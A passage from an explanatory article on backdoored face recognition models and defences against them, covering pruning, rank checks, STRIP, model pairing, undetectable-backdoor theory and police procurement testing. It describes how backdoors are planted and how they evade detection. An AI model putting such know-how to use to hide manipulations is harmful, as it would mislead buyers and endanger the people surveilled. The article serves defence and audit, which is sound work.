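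In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) pruned the last convolutional layer (the last layer that scans the image for local patterns) of three backdoored networks. On DeepID, the face network that Chen and colleagues had also attacked, the attack's success rate dropped from 99% to 0%. It dropped from 77% to 13% on a speech network and from 98% to 35% on a traffic-sign network. They warned that an attacker who expects pruning can design the backdoor to survive it, so they proposed following the pruning with more training on clean images.

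Wenger and colleagues did not test this defence because it requires a set of images known to be clean, which their scenario did not allow. Li and colleagues tried a different kind of pruning against the striped photographs from their flickering lamp. They removed units whose activity rose above a limit, since a trigger may activate some units unusually strongly. Lowering the limit made the attack succeed less often, but also made the model worse at recognising people who were not victims.

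Pruning does not require a list of names, so a user could apply it to an open-set extractor. But it changes everyone's embedding, so the user would have to recompute the whole gallery from the original photographs and set the threshold again. The result on DeepID does not show how much accuracy a modern extractor would lose.

### Looking for a missing dimension

Shattering and merging leave a defender with no trigger to reconstruct and no poisoned images to sort. Zehavi and colleagues argue that existing defences therefore miss these edits, though they did not report testing any. They propose a check that takes a single calculation on the last layer.

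The last layer of FaceNet has a weight matrix with 512 rows, one for each number in the embedding. Ordinary training is noisy, so no row is an exact linear combination of the others, and the matrix has a full rank of 512. Flattening the embedding space along one direction makes the rows linearly dependent and reduces the rank to 511.

For example, a table with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) has rank 2. Flattening the direction (0.6, 0.8) with Zehavi and colleagues' formula turns the rows into (0.64, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.36). The second row is now −0.75 times the first, so the rank is 1.

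Standard software can detect a lost dimension by computing the singular values of the layer's weight matrix, which measure how strongly the layer stretches its input in each of 512 independent directions. A single edit makes one singular value zero, and shattering ten people in the same copy of the model should make ten of them zero. Zehavi and colleagues found that the other singular values barely changed.

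The check needs no images and takes seconds, so anyone who has the weights has little reason to skip it. If the layer lacks full rank, the vendor should explain why. The reason may be innocent, such as compression. An attacker can evade the check, so a layer with full rank may still have been edited.

### Blending the incoming image

STRIP inspects each image as it arrives. It blends the image with a series of clean photographs of other people and records the name the model gives each blend. The names should vary for an ordinary face, because each blend mixes in somebody else's features. A strong trigger stays visible in every blend, so the model keeps giving the target's name. STRIP measures the variation by the entropy of the model's answers:

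$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log_2 p_k$$

Here *pₖ* is the probability of person *k*. For a model that recognises ten people, the entropy is 0 if it always predicts the same person and 3.3 if all ten are equally likely. STRIP rejects images whose entropy is too low.

Wenger and colleagues set STRIP's threshold so that it would reject 5% of clean images. The share of triggered images it caught ranged from 11% for the outline tattoo to 41% for sunglasses. They suggest that physical triggers fade when STRIP blends the image with another. For example, a spectacle frame with a brightness of 40 differs by 160 levels from a cheek with a brightness of 200. After an equal blend with a photograph whose cheek is also at 200, the difference is 80. A bright artificial pattern with sharp edges would be easier to recognise after blending.

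STRIP also assumes that the trigger works on anyone's face. A one-to-one attack works only if the model recognises the impostor as well as the trigger, and blending in other faces disturbs the impostor's features. The model's predictions would then vary much as they do for a clean image.

### Asking other AI models to spot the trigger

A defence can also examine the images themselves. *Resurrecting Trust in Facial Recognition* describes BA-BAM, which uses a separate classifier to pick out poisoned images and adds random noise to them. It reduced the attack's success rate to 20% or less, but also lowered accuracy by up to 2.4%.

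Some of the same researchers later replaced the classifier with vision-language models, general-purpose AI systems that can describe a picture in words. *From Detection to Correction* presents their method, TrueBiometric, which sends each image to five such models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and prompts them to look for stickers, unnatural makeup, digitally inserted glasses and similar oddities. If at least three of the five report one, the system treats the image as poisoned and tries to repair it.

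The researchers tested 100 images from each of two face datasets. The models' combined vote correctly identified all 27 poisoned faces but wrongly flagged 6 of the 173 clean ones. With only 27 poisoned images, the true miss rate could be as high as about 10%. The vote was less accurate than GPT-4.1 alone, which classified all 200 faces correctly. Claude Sonnet 4 missed 3 of the 10 poisoned images in one dataset and flagged almost half of the clean ones.

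The paper also claims to repair 100% of poisoned images, but this is little evidence that the trigger is gone. The repair step adjusts the pixels until a classifier trained on clean data gives the correct name. Adversarial examples are made with the same kind of search, which can get a classifier to give almost any name to almost any picture. The paper calls the changes visually imperceptible, but the largest change to any pixel averaged 22% of the full brightness range on one dataset and 33% on the other.

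The repair also requires the person's true name, which is what a working system is meant to determine. At a passport gate, the only name available is the one in the passport, and using it would alter an impostor's picture until it matched the passport holder. The repair also requires a classifier trained on clean data, but a user who had a trustworthy one could simply use it for recognition.

Detection without repair might still be useful for screening photographs at enrolment. It would miss triggers that look normal, such as a smile or an ordinary pair of glasses, and would find nothing when the backdoor responds to a person's natural face. The researchers submitted the images through commercial web interfaces, which a police force could hardly do with its watchlist.

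### Comparing two models

Idiap designed its model pairing method for open-set face recognition models, and it needs only their embeddings. It uses two models trained by different people. If one has a backdoor, the two should identify the person in a triggered image differently.

Embeddings from two models are not directly comparable, because each training run arranges faces in its own way and the lists may even differ in length. Earlier research had found that a simple linear formula can convert one face model's embeddings approximately into another's. Unnervik and colleagues use

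$$e_{\text{trs}}=W\,e_{\text{prb}}+c$$

where *e*_prb is the embedding from one model, which they call the probe model, and *e*_trs is its translation into the space of the other, the reference model. The table of weights *W* and the list of numbers *c* come from a short training run. The defender feeds the same faces to both models and adjusts *W* and *c* to maximise the cosine similarity between the translated embedding and the reference model's own. About 13,000 photographs are enough. They need no names, and the training takes seconds on an ordinary graphics card.

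A simplified example with two-number embeddings shows how this exposes a backdoor. Suppose the probe model places Rowan Atkinson at (1, 0) and Bruce Lee at (0, 1), while the reference model places Atkinson at (0, 1) and Lee at (−1, 0). The translation is then a quarter turn:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad c=\begin{pmatrix}0\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

For an ordinary photograph of Lee, the translated embedding is (−1, 0), which matches the reference model's output, so the similarity is 1. When Lee shows the trigger, the backdoored probe model outputs Atkinson's embedding, (1, 0), which translates to (0, 1). The reference model still outputs (−1, 0), so the similarity falls to 0 and the system flags the image.

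Unnervik and colleagues paired backdoored FaceNet models with clean ones, with other backdoored ones, and with an off-the-shelf model from InsightFace, an open-source face recognition project. They set the similarity threshold based on how many clean images the user is willing to have flagged. The middle columns of the table cover ten combinations of trigger and models in which at least one model had a backdoor. The last column covers pairs of clean models shown the same triggers, so every flag in it is a false alarm.

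| Clean images flagged | Triggered images missed, range | Triggered images missed, average | Triggered images flagged by clean pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 14.48–91.25% | 59% | 0% |
| 1% | 0.56–49.30% | 22% | 0–4.17% |
| 5% | 0–12.78% | 4% | 13.33–31.10% |

The method works well only if the user accepts many false alarms. At an airport that processes 100,000 travellers a day, a 5% false-alarm rate would send 5,000 of them to an officer. A 1% rate would send 1,000, but almost half of the triggered images would get through in the worst combination of models and trigger. That combination used InsightFace as the reference model, a backdoored FaceNet as the probe model and the large checkerboard as the trigger.

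The false alarm rate in service could be higher than the rate chosen when setting the threshold. Unnervik and colleagues set the threshold on high-quality portraits from FFHQ, but their triggered images were web photographs from CASIA-WebFace. With the threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate, pairs of clean models flagged between 13% and 29% of the images with the small square, which hides very little of the face. The difference between the datasets probably explains part of this. A user would need to set the threshold on images from their own cameras, and two clean models might often disagree on blurred street footage.

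Pairing still worked when both models had backdoors, as long as the backdoors were different. At the 5% setting, such pairs missed 2.0% of images with the large trigger and 3.6% of those with the small one. An attacker would have to plant the same backdoor, with the same people and trigger, in both models to defeat the method, which is harder if the user buys them from two vendors.

Unnervik and colleagues expect the method to work best against the most effective backdoors, because these move the impostor's embedding furthest, but their results do not yet support this. At the 1% setting, the pairs missed an average of 24% of images with the large trigger and 20% of those with the small one, although the large trigger had been much easier to plant. Some backdoored networks had also become worse at recognising the impostor without the trigger, which made clean and triggered images harder to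 tell apart.

The user has to run two models on every image, and a flag does not show which one has the backdoor. But the two embeddings point to the two people involved, and the flagged image probably contains the trigger. The experiments used only digital triggers, so it is unknown how well the method detects physical triggers such as a sticky note or a pair of glasses.

Pairing might also catch shattering, which no trigger-based method can. A shattered person's embedding loses the part that the person's photographs share, so its translation should look nothing like the other model's embedding. Nobody has tested this. Pairing would help little against a backdoor in the face detector if both extractors receive the same cropped image, because two clean extractors could produce embeddings of a skewed face or a square of stripes that match after translation.

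### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, runs the TrojAI programme, in which teams compete to write software that distinguishes backdoored models from clean ones. Zehavi and colleagues cite a similar challenge at the 2022 NeurIPS conference, whose organisers wrote that little was known about the balance between attack and defence. Theoretical work from the same year shows that no practical test can detect some backdoors.

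*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) considers a customer who hires a dishonest company to train a classifier. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change the classifier's answer on any input by altering the input slightly. The paper proves two results about a customer who does not have the key.

The first result applies to any classifier, but only if the customer can submit inputs and see the answers but cannot examine the weights. Even a customer with access to both the clean and the backdoored versions cannot find, in any feasible amount of computing time, an input on which they differ. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as most of modern cryptography does. Ordinary accuracy tests therefore cannot reveal such a backdoor, however large the test set.

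In the second result, the customer sees all the weights and the training data and still cannot tell whether the model is clean. This is a much stronger guarantee, but the proof covers only certain simple networks in which some weights keep random values, and it assumes that particular mathematical problems are hard. Face recognition extractors are much deeper, and training adjusts all their layers, so the theorem does not show that a backdoor in such an extractor can be hidden from someone who has the weights. It also does not imply that the backdoors in the experiments above are undetectable, since the attackers did not use these techniques.

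Later work has extended the result and also found ways around it. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) covers more general networks whose weights are visible, provided the company has first scrambled the network with a strong form of cryptographic obfuscation. Such obfuscation is still far from practical for large programs.

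In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that a user can sometimes remove a backdoor without being able to detect it. The user queries the model on many related, randomised inputs and combines the answers, so that a single altered input no longer decides the outcome. Their proofs require the correct answer to be a simple mathematical function of the input, such as a nearly linear one. Nobody has shown that a face's identity depends on its pixels in such a simple way.

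The impossibility theorems also concern a customer who must find the backdoor without seeing it used. When an attacker presents an altered image, the backdoored model gives a wrong answer that an independently trained model may not give. The theorems therefore do not rule out model pairing, which checks for such disagreements but can detect a backdoor only when someone tries to use it.

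## What testing can tell the buyer of a vendor's model

Essex Police, in the east of England, has used live face recognition since August 2024. The system compares people passing a camera with a watchlist and alerts officers to possible matches. The force has a contract with Digital Barriers for software made by Corsight. Jennings (2026) reports in *Equality impact assessment* that Britain had no agreed national standard when the force chose the software, so each force had to ask its supplier for whatever independent results existed. Corsight provided results from 2022 tests by NIST and the US Department of Homeland Security. The campaign group Big Brother Watch later accused the force of believing the company's claims and deploying a system it had never tested.

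POST, the UK parliament's science advisory office, reports that other British forces also rely mainly on software from private companies such as NEC, Cognitec and Idemia. A buyer usually receives a compiled program without the training data and can seldom read the weights, so it can only test the software from the outside.

### How NIST tests a compiled program

In NIST's Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE), vendors submit compiled programs and NIST runs them on its own collections of photographs. NIST's 2019 one-to-many report describes the entries as prototypes from the suppliers' research laboratories, so a police force may later buy a different program from the one NIST tested. NIST (2020) does not describe how the algorithms work, because they arrive as sealed programs. That test used frontal mugshots, profile views and webcam pictures.

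The one-to-one test sets each algorithm's threshold to give a chosen false match rate, then measures the false non-match rate. Biometric Update reported that an Iris ID algorithm wrongly rejected 1.08% of genuine pairs of border photographs when the threshold allowed one false match in a million.

A model with a planted behaviour could do as well as the best programs in the one-to-many test. The test measures how often a search fails to find a person who is in the gallery, and how often a search for someone who is not there returns a false match. According to ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024), one of the best programs, from NEC, missed the right person in 0.15% of searches. Vendors advertise such results, as IDEMIA Public Security (2026) did in August when it announced a top performance in the test under a headline about its leadership in trusted biometrics.

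### Testing the Essex system

Two groups of researchers tested Corsight's software after Essex Police had begun using it. One group was at the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, and reported its results in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026). The laboratory used video from 2022, originally made to test an NEC algorithm. In the video, 401 recruits (actors, extras and police cadets) each walk past police cameras about ten times, among ordinary crowds in London and Cardiff. The watchlist held a photograph of each recruit and about 180,000 custody photographs of other people.

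The laboratory ran the video through the software twice, once with the recruits on the watchlist and once without them. In the first run, it measured the share of the recruits' passes past the camera in which the software identified the right person. In the second, any alert triggered by a recruit was false.

| Threshold | Passes identified correctly | False alerts in the test | False alert rate expected with 18,000 photographs |
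|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 48 | 1 in 830 |
| 50 | 91.7% | 21 | 1 in 1,900 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 7 | 1 in 5,700 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 2 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 63 | 83.1% | 0 | Below 1 in 20,000 |

The last column assumes that a watchlist a tenth of the size produces a tenth of the false alerts. Essex Police uses a threshold of 55, where the estimate is based on seven false alerts involving three people.

The 89% figure probably overstates how well the software would work for police, because each recruit's watchlist photograph was taken on the same day as the video. The police may have photographed a wanted person years ago. Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* describes the other test, in which the University of Cambridge had 188 actors walk past cameras. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex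 Police pause* reports that the system identified only 50.7% of people on the watchlist at the same threshold. Cameras, lighting, watchlist photographs and the software version could all have contributed to the difference. A buyer who had only the laboratory's result would have expected far fewer misses.

A force learns even less about misses from routine use. By February 2026, Jennings had counted four false alerts among about 2.6 million faces, but nobody knows how many people on the watchlist passed the cameras without setting off an alert. The force resumed deployments in April 2026. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* reports a company claim of no false matches among 353,000 faces, but a system that had stopped recognising one wanted person would produce the same figure.

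A short trial does not measure even the false alert rate very precisely. Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK POC of live facial recognition* describes an immigration enforcement trial that recorded no false alerts among about 7,500 faces. That result is compatible with a true rate as high as about 1 in 2,500.

### Why an average hides one person

Suppose a vendor has altered a model so that it always fails to match photographs of one particular person in a population of 10 million, and a tester draws 10,000 people at random and compares two photographs of each. The sample has a 0.1% chance of including that person. If it does, the model makes one extra error in 10,000 comparisons, which raises the average false non-match rate by only 0.01 percentage points.

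The target would add only one miss, and chance variation would hide such a small rise. A model that misses 0.15% of people, like NEC's in the one-to-many test, would miss 15 people out of 10,000 on average, and this number would typically vary by about four either way between samples.

A larger test has a better chance of including the target, but the target then affects the average less.

| People tested | Chance of including the target | Rise in the average if included |
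|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.01 percentage points |
| 100,000 | 1% | 0.001 percentage points |
| 1,000,000 | 10% | 0.0001 percentage points |

If *n* is the number of people tested and *N* the population, the expected rise is the chance of including the target multiplied by the target's effect on the average:

$$\frac{n}{N}\times\frac{1}{n}=\frac{1}{N}$$

Testing more people does not make the average miss rate more informative about one target, because a larger test is more likely to include the target but gives each person proportionally less weight. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) used 26.6 million photographs of 12.3 million people. Even if NIST had tested all of them, one person the model always missed would have raised the average by only about 0.000008 percentage points.

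A merge of two people is even harder to find by random sampling, because both must be in the sample. If the tester draws 10,000 people from 10 million, the chance of that is about one in a million. The sample would also contain about 50 million different-person pairs. At a false match rate of one in a million, the test would produce about 50 ordinary false matches, and the merged pair, if sampled, would add only one more.

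A tester could ignore the average and list everyone the model always misses. This requires several photographs of each person, but the dataset used by Grother and colleagues has only about 2.2 per person, so the list would consist largely of people with a single bad photograph.

The National Physical Laboratory calculated a separate rate for each recruit, over about ten passes. Judging by the published margin of error, these rates varied by about 18 percentage points around the average, nearly twice the variation that chance would produce if everyone were equally easy to recognise. Some misses that aren't caused by manipulation therefore cluster on particular people, so a recruit whom the model always missed might just seem hard to recognise.

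Fugitives are also unlikely to volunteer as extras. Targets were more likely to be among the roughly 116,000 people in the custody photographs, but the test did not measure whether the software could recognise them. The laboratory had no video of these people, except any who happened to be in the crowd, and it discarded the results for the crowd.

### Triggers that never appear in the test

A test can reveal a trigger only if someone in the test displays it. If one person in 100,000 happened to wear the object that acts as the trigger, a test of 10,000 people would have about a 10% chance of including such a person.

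The tester might still not recognise what had happened, because people in hats and sunglasses sometimes fail to match their own photographs even without a backdoor. The National Physical Laboratory's test let recruits walk past in sunglasses but enrolled them without glasses or masks, so an all-to-one backdoor would probably have caused no false matches between them.

### Testing the people most likely to be targets

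A police force can improve its chances of detecting manipulation by testing people whom someone might want to hide, using photographs it already has. The laboratory's watchlist has 180,000 custody pictures of about 116,000 people, so the police had photographed some of them more than once. The force could use the program exactly as the vendor delivered it to compare each of these people's photographs with one another, and list anyone whose photographs never match.

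Suppose 30,000 people have two photographs each and the model fails to match 1% of the pairs. The list of failures would contain about 300 people, most of them with poor photographs or faces that had changed. A person shattered by the method of Zehavi and colleagues would almost certainly be on it. The force could then run the 300 pairs through a second model and examine any that the second model matched easily.

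The force could use the same photographs to find merged people. It would compare everyone in the collection with everyone else, then check the matching pairs with the second model. Some pairs would turn out to be relatives, or one person with records under two names.

This audit needs only match results, so a buyer without access to embeddings can use it. Le Roux and colleagues object that model pairing would require a deployed system to run several networks at once, at least one of them clean. The audit avoids part of this objection because the second model runs only while the force is testing. But the two models need to be independent. A buyer who got one from Digital Barriers and the other directly from Corsight could end up with the same algorithm twice.

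The audit covers only people whose photographs the force already has, so it would miss a foreign agent with no custody record. A border agency would need to repeat it with old passport photographs. No published study has tried the audit on a model altered without the testers' knowledge.

### Trying out hats, glasses and sticky notes

To look for triggers, a tester could photograph volunteers with and without ordinary objects such as sunglasses, bandanas, face stickers and coloured notes. For each object, the tester would check whether the model matches different people wearing it, and whether it fails to match anyone wearing it to their own photograph without it. Ten volunteers give 45 pairs per object. The tester would have to repeat the comparisons with a second model, because large sunglasses can make an unmanipulated model match different people too.

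This test would probably have exposed the sticky-note backdoor that Le Roux and colleagues planted, if the tester had tried a beige note. It would be much less reliable against a trigger that depends on one exact design, like the sunglasses of Chen and colleagues, and it would not find a one-to-one backdoor unless the impostor was among the volunteers. If an object produces matches only in the vendor's model, the buyer has good reason to investigate, but a clean result is only weak evidence that the model has no backdoor.

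### Is the deployed version the one that was tested?

Test results can go out of date when the software changes. After the Cambridge test found that the system identified Black people more often than others, the force paused its deployments and asked the provider to improve the algorithm. Vibe 107.6's *Essex Police pauses use of live facial recognition cameras* reports that the force believes an update has corrected the problem. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) confirms that the provider made changes and was working on more. It uses both earlier tests to justify the threshold of 55, but doesn't give a version number for the software in use now. Small changes to an algorithm can alter its scores, so a threshold chosen for one version may not suit the next.

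Test results cited for one product can come from a test of another. Biometric Update reports a complaint by Big Brother Watch that a police force had cited a threshold of "0.6 or above", a figure from a laboratory test of the NEC algorithm that other forces use.

Cryptographic hashes can reveal a swapped program as well as swapped training images. The tester publishes the hash of every file in the tested program, and the buyer compares these with the hashes of the installed files, repeating the check after each update. Matching hashes show that nobody has added a backdoor by changing those files since the test, but not that the tested program was free of backdoors.

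If the vendor runs the model on its own servers, the buyer has no files to check but can submit the same photographs at intervals and compare the scores. This could reveal a shattering edit even if none of the photographs shows the target, because the edit slightly changes the distances between other people's photographs. The test would work only if the software reported scores very precisely, and a vendor that recognised the test photographs could defeat it by processing them with an unaltered copy of the model.

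### How likely is an attack through training?

Researchers disagree about how seriously a buyer should take this threat. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* calls attacks on training data "far from feasible", but it is discussing attacks by outsiders. Le Roux and colleagues, several of whom work for the technology company Thales, point out that suppliers need several specialised models and commonly outsource data collection and training. They give no figures for this. Each contractor is another party who could tamper with a model.

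Someone with access might not choose such an attack. For impersonation, it is often easier to have an accomplice enrol while wearing an adversarial pattern. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* tested this on five commercial services and three devices and found success rates of up to 100%.

A simpler way to hide a wanted person is to have a corrupt official delete the watchlist entry or replace the photograph. Changing the threshold would be cruder. In the laboratory's test, raising it from 55 to 63 still left 83% of passes identified, so this would not reliably hide anyone. Lowering it to 45 produced almost seven times as many false alerts, which officers would soon notice.

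But altering a watchlist is hard for some attackers. Zehavi and colleagues note that watchlist photographs often come from carefully maintained government databases and that passports are hard to forge. Essex Police also draws up a new watchlist for each deployment and records what kind of people are on it, so a corrupt official might have to intervene repeatedly and could leave evidence. A vendor would have to alter the model only once. A force's own staff are therefore more likely to tamper with the watchlist than the model, while planting a behaviour in the model makes most sense for a vendor, or for a state that can put pressure on one.

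### No confirmed case, and little chance of finding one

None of the papers on either side of this dispute reports a confirmed backdoor in a deployed face recognition system. This is some evidence that such backdoors are not in widespread use, since someone would probably have noticed a crude one by now. It is weak evidence against attacks targeting one or two people, because the usual tests would miss them.

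A single wrong result would also be unlikely to make anyone suspect the vendor, because many users have already experienced ordinary errors. In a survey for *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems*, 35 of 73 people who had used face recognition said it had mistaken them for somebody else, and 59 said it had failed to recognise them.

Regulators can be slow to learn even of flaws that nobody planted. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) reports that the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, had only just learned of a historical bias in the algorithm that forces across the UK use to search the Police National Database, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. That bias affected whole groups, so ordinary statistics could reveal it. To confirm a planted behaviour, an investigator would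 have to find the person or trigger that sets it off, reproduce the error, rule out a fault in training and show that somebody had caused it deliberately. A buyer with only a compiled program might manage the first two steps, but would need the vendor's training records or earlier versions of the model for the others.

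## What surveillance buyers and regulators can require of vendors

Nobody has confirmed a planted behaviour in a deployed face recognition model, but there are documented disputes over what surveillance equipment vendors have built. *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* (2020), by the American video surveillance research company IPVM, describes a document marked confidential that Huawei had left on its public European website. Huawei deleted the document soon after IPVM asked for comment.

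The document dates from 2018. According to The Standard's *Huawei and Megvii tested software to alert police to Uighurs, report says*, the two companies were checking whether Megvii's face recognition software would run on the cameras, servers and cloud computing that Huawei supplied. The features they tested included an alert for Uyghurs, a mainly Muslim ethnic group from north-western China who have faced severe state repression.

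Huawei replied that the work was "simply a test and it has not seen real-world application" (Weiss, 2020, *Huawei, Megvii Designed Facial Recognition System to Target Uighur Minorities*). The document is consistent with this, since it records a test and does not show that any police force used the alert. Megvii said that its technology was not designed to target ethnic groups. This is harder to accept, because an alarm for one ethnic group targets that group whatever the rest of the software is for. The Atlantic's *The Tech Site That Took On China's Surveillance State* (2023) reports that a European executive resigned from Huawei shortly after the story came out.

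The United States bars federal agencies from buying surveillance equipment made by Hikvision and Dahua, two large Chinese camera makers, on national security grounds. In December 2026, Hikvision confirmed that it would stop supplying cameras to the American market. Security Today's *Hikvision to Withdraw from U.S. Security Camera Marketplace* (2026) links the decision to years of tightening restrictions.

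India regulates surveillance cameras through certification. The Free Press Journal's *India To Ban Chinese Hikvision, Dahua & TP-Link CCTV Cameras* (2026) describes rules under which manufacturers must disclose where a camera's main chip comes from, and accredited laboratories must test the camera for weaknesses that would let someone control it remotely. India had certified 507 models shortly before the deadline of 1 April 2026, after which Hikvision, Dahua and TP-Link could not sell internet-connected cameras there.

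### Features, flaws and hidden behaviour

The Uyghur alert was a specified feature that the companies named in a test report, and a customer who bought it would have known what it did. Documents and sales material can prove that such a feature exists, without anyone examining the model.

An ordinary software flaw is a mistake that lets an outsider into a device. In September 2021, Hikvision disclosed one in the web server built into many of its cameras. Anyone who could reach an affected camera over a network could run commands on it without a password. A laboratory can find such flaws by attacking the device, and the maker can fix them with an update.

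A behaviour hidden in a model's weights would pass both kinds of check. An extractor altered to miss one person still computes embeddings as its program specifies, without opening a network connection or running unauthorised code. Sales brochures would not disclose that it fails to recognise that person. The word "backdoor" adds to the confusion because, in arguments about Chinese cameras, it usually means a hidden way to log in to the device.

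Evidence about a vendor's conduct can still be a good reason to buy elsewhere. A company that would build an alarm triggered by a person's ethnicity for one government might also hide someone from its face recognition system at that government's request. But this is an inference about the company's motives, not evidence that its models contain a backdoor. A camera can also pass India's laboratory tests while running a backdoored face detector.

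Regulators can ban a device without examining the model inside it. On 22 October 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which controls whether radio devices can be sold in the United States, blocked a dashboard camera and a wireless video transmitter in the first bans under a new rule. Smalley (2026) reported in *FCC bans two devices with surveillance chips linked to Huawei* that both contained chips from Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon, which advertises built-in face detection algorithms. The FCC could ban the devices because HiSilicon is on its list of companies it considers a security threat, so it did not have to show that the face detector did anything wrong.

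Rules that exclude distrusted companies are easy to enforce, but they offer no protection when a trusted vendor hires a dishonest training contractor or builds on a tampered model from a public library. A rule about cameras also has little effect on recognition software that runs on a server and accepts video from any camera.

### Records of the training data

A buyer can require the vendor to list each training image's source, download date, hash and labeller, and to state how many images the dataset has of each person. The hashes would reveal images that someone had swapped at an expired web address. The counts would expose the false-label attack of Le Roux and colleagues, because it adds too many images to one person's folder.

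A careful vendor should already keep most of these records for a new dataset, so requiring them would add little work. The information may no longer exist for an old collection of scraped photographs.

The main weakness of the record is that the vendor writes it. A dishonest vendor can omit the poisoned images, or it can list every training image truthfully and then edit the model's weights after training, as Zehavi and colleagues did.

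### Training under the buyer's control

Ruling out tampering by the vendor requires someone else to run the training. The vendor could give its training program to a government laboratory, which would train the model from random weights on photographs it had checked itself. This would prevent the vendor from altering the loss function, editing the weights or starting from a model that already had a backdoor, provided the laboratory also checked the program for instructions that do these things. If the laboratory used the vendor's photographs instead, poisoned images among them could still plant a backdoor.

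The main obstacle would probably be getting lawful access to millions of labelled photographs. With fewer photographs, the laboratory's model would probably be less accurate than the vendor's. Computing power is much easier to obtain. Jain and colleagues trained their phone scanner on two graphics processors, and a national agency could afford the extra computing power that a large extractor needs.

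Even if nobody deployed the laboratory's model, it could serve as the independent second model in an audit of custody photographs. Fine-tuning the vendor's finished model would be cheaper than training a new one, but Unnervik and colleagues still regard a fine-tuned third-party model as a risk.

### Access to the weights

A buyer who has the model's weights can run the rank check and many of the other published detection methods. A backdoor learned during training need not reduce the rank, so passing the rank check does not show that the model has no backdoor.

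Access to the weights also creates a security risk, because anyone who copies them can design adversarial patterns for that exact model. In experiments by Lovisotto and colleagues, an impostor's glasses worked far less often when they were designed with a different extractor from the system's. A buyer can reduce the risk by sending inspectors to the vendor's premises, where they run their own checks on a computer with no network connection and take away only the results. The inspectors would also need to hash the file they inspected and compare the hash with that of the file the vendor delivers.

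### Signed model versions

A digital signature shows who approved a file and whether it has changed since. The vendor computes the file's hash and combines it with a secret key to produce a short code. The buyer checks this code with a matching public key each time the system starts. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so the check fails.

Signing the model file and checking the signature would stop the intruder Dumford and Scheirer imagined. It would also stop someone from passing off an edited copy of a public model as the original, provided the original developer had signed it. Signing and checking a file of a few hundred megabytes takes seconds.

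A vendor, or an employee with access to its signing key, can sign a manipulated model. A second signature from the laboratory that tested the file would at least prove that the installed model is the one tested. Neither signature helps much if the vendor runs the model on its own servers, and the same is true of plain hashes.

### Models from two vendors

The benefit of a second model depends on how the buyer combines the two models' outputs. Suppose two models each miss 10% of wanted people and give one false alert per 5,700 faces, about the rate estimated for Essex. Suppose also that someone has altered the first model so that it always misses one particular wanted person. If the models' other errors are independent, the results are as follows.

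| Rule for raising an alert | Misses for an ordinary wanted person | Misses for the hidden person | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first model matches | 10% | 100% | 1 in 5,700 |
| Either model matches | 1% | 10% | About 1 in 2,850 |
| Both models match | 19% | 100% | About 1 in 32 million |

A police force that runs two models to search for wanted people should act on a match from either, although this could produce up to twice as many false alerts. A passport gate should require both models to match, because an impostor who has a backdoor in one must then also fool the other. If each model wrongly rejects 1% of honest travellers, requiring both to match could reject nearly 2%. At an airport with 100,000 travellers a day, that would send almost 1,000 more people to an officer each day.

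Real models tend to fail on the same blurred pictures and confuse the same lookalikes, so the two models' errors would not be fully independent. The models may also share poisoned training data. If two competing vendors download the same public dataset, images that an attacker has replaced at its expired web addresses would reach both. The buyer should therefore compare the vendors' data records as well as check that they are different companies. A second model also requires another licence and more computing.

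### Supervised enrolment

In supervised enrolment, an official photographs the person in ordinary light after they remove any glasses, stickers or heavy makeup. This stops an accomplice from enrolling with a trigger or an adversarial pattern.

Police custody photographs are usually taken under supervision already, so the extra work falls mainly on passport offices that accept pictures sent in by applicants. Those offices would have to bring applicants to a counter or a supervised booth. Enrolment checks do not protect against shattering, merging or a one-to-one backdoor, because the stored photograph in those attacks shows a bare face. They also do not stop someone from wearing a trigger in front of the camera later to avoid a match.

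### Human review of matches

An officer who compares the two photographs can reject a false match between people who look different, but may well accept one between lookalikes. Review takes staff time in proportion to the number of alerts. It cannot correct a miss in live surveillance, because a miss produces no alert for the officer to check.

Reviewers also have to understand that a match can be wrong. In *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, reported on retrospective searches, which compare an image from, say, a security camera with custody photographs. It found that some less experienced investigators did not always realise they had to corroborate a possible match with further enquiries. According to Big Brother Watch, the inspectors also found officers who treated the software's scores as entirely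 accurate and forces that did not record how they used it. Without those records, an investigator who later suspected manipulation would have trouble working out which searches had gone wrong.

### Tests after each update

A contract can require the vendor to announce each update, give it a version number and keep the previous version available. The force would then repeat its audit of custody photographs and its trials with ordinary objects before installing the new version, though these checks would still miss any trigger that nobody tried.

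Testing an update delays any fixes it contains. Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* cites laboratory results for the vendor Cognitec as evidence that relying on a years-old algorithm can produce large differences in accuracy between demographic groups. A buyer that refuses updates to avoid new backdoors may therefore keep an old bias. A sensible contract would set a deadline for testing and let the police force suspend use in the meantime.

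### The EU's postponed duty to resist poisoning

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning (manipulation of training data) and model poisoning (manipulation of pretrained components). The Act also requires vendors to document where their training data came from.

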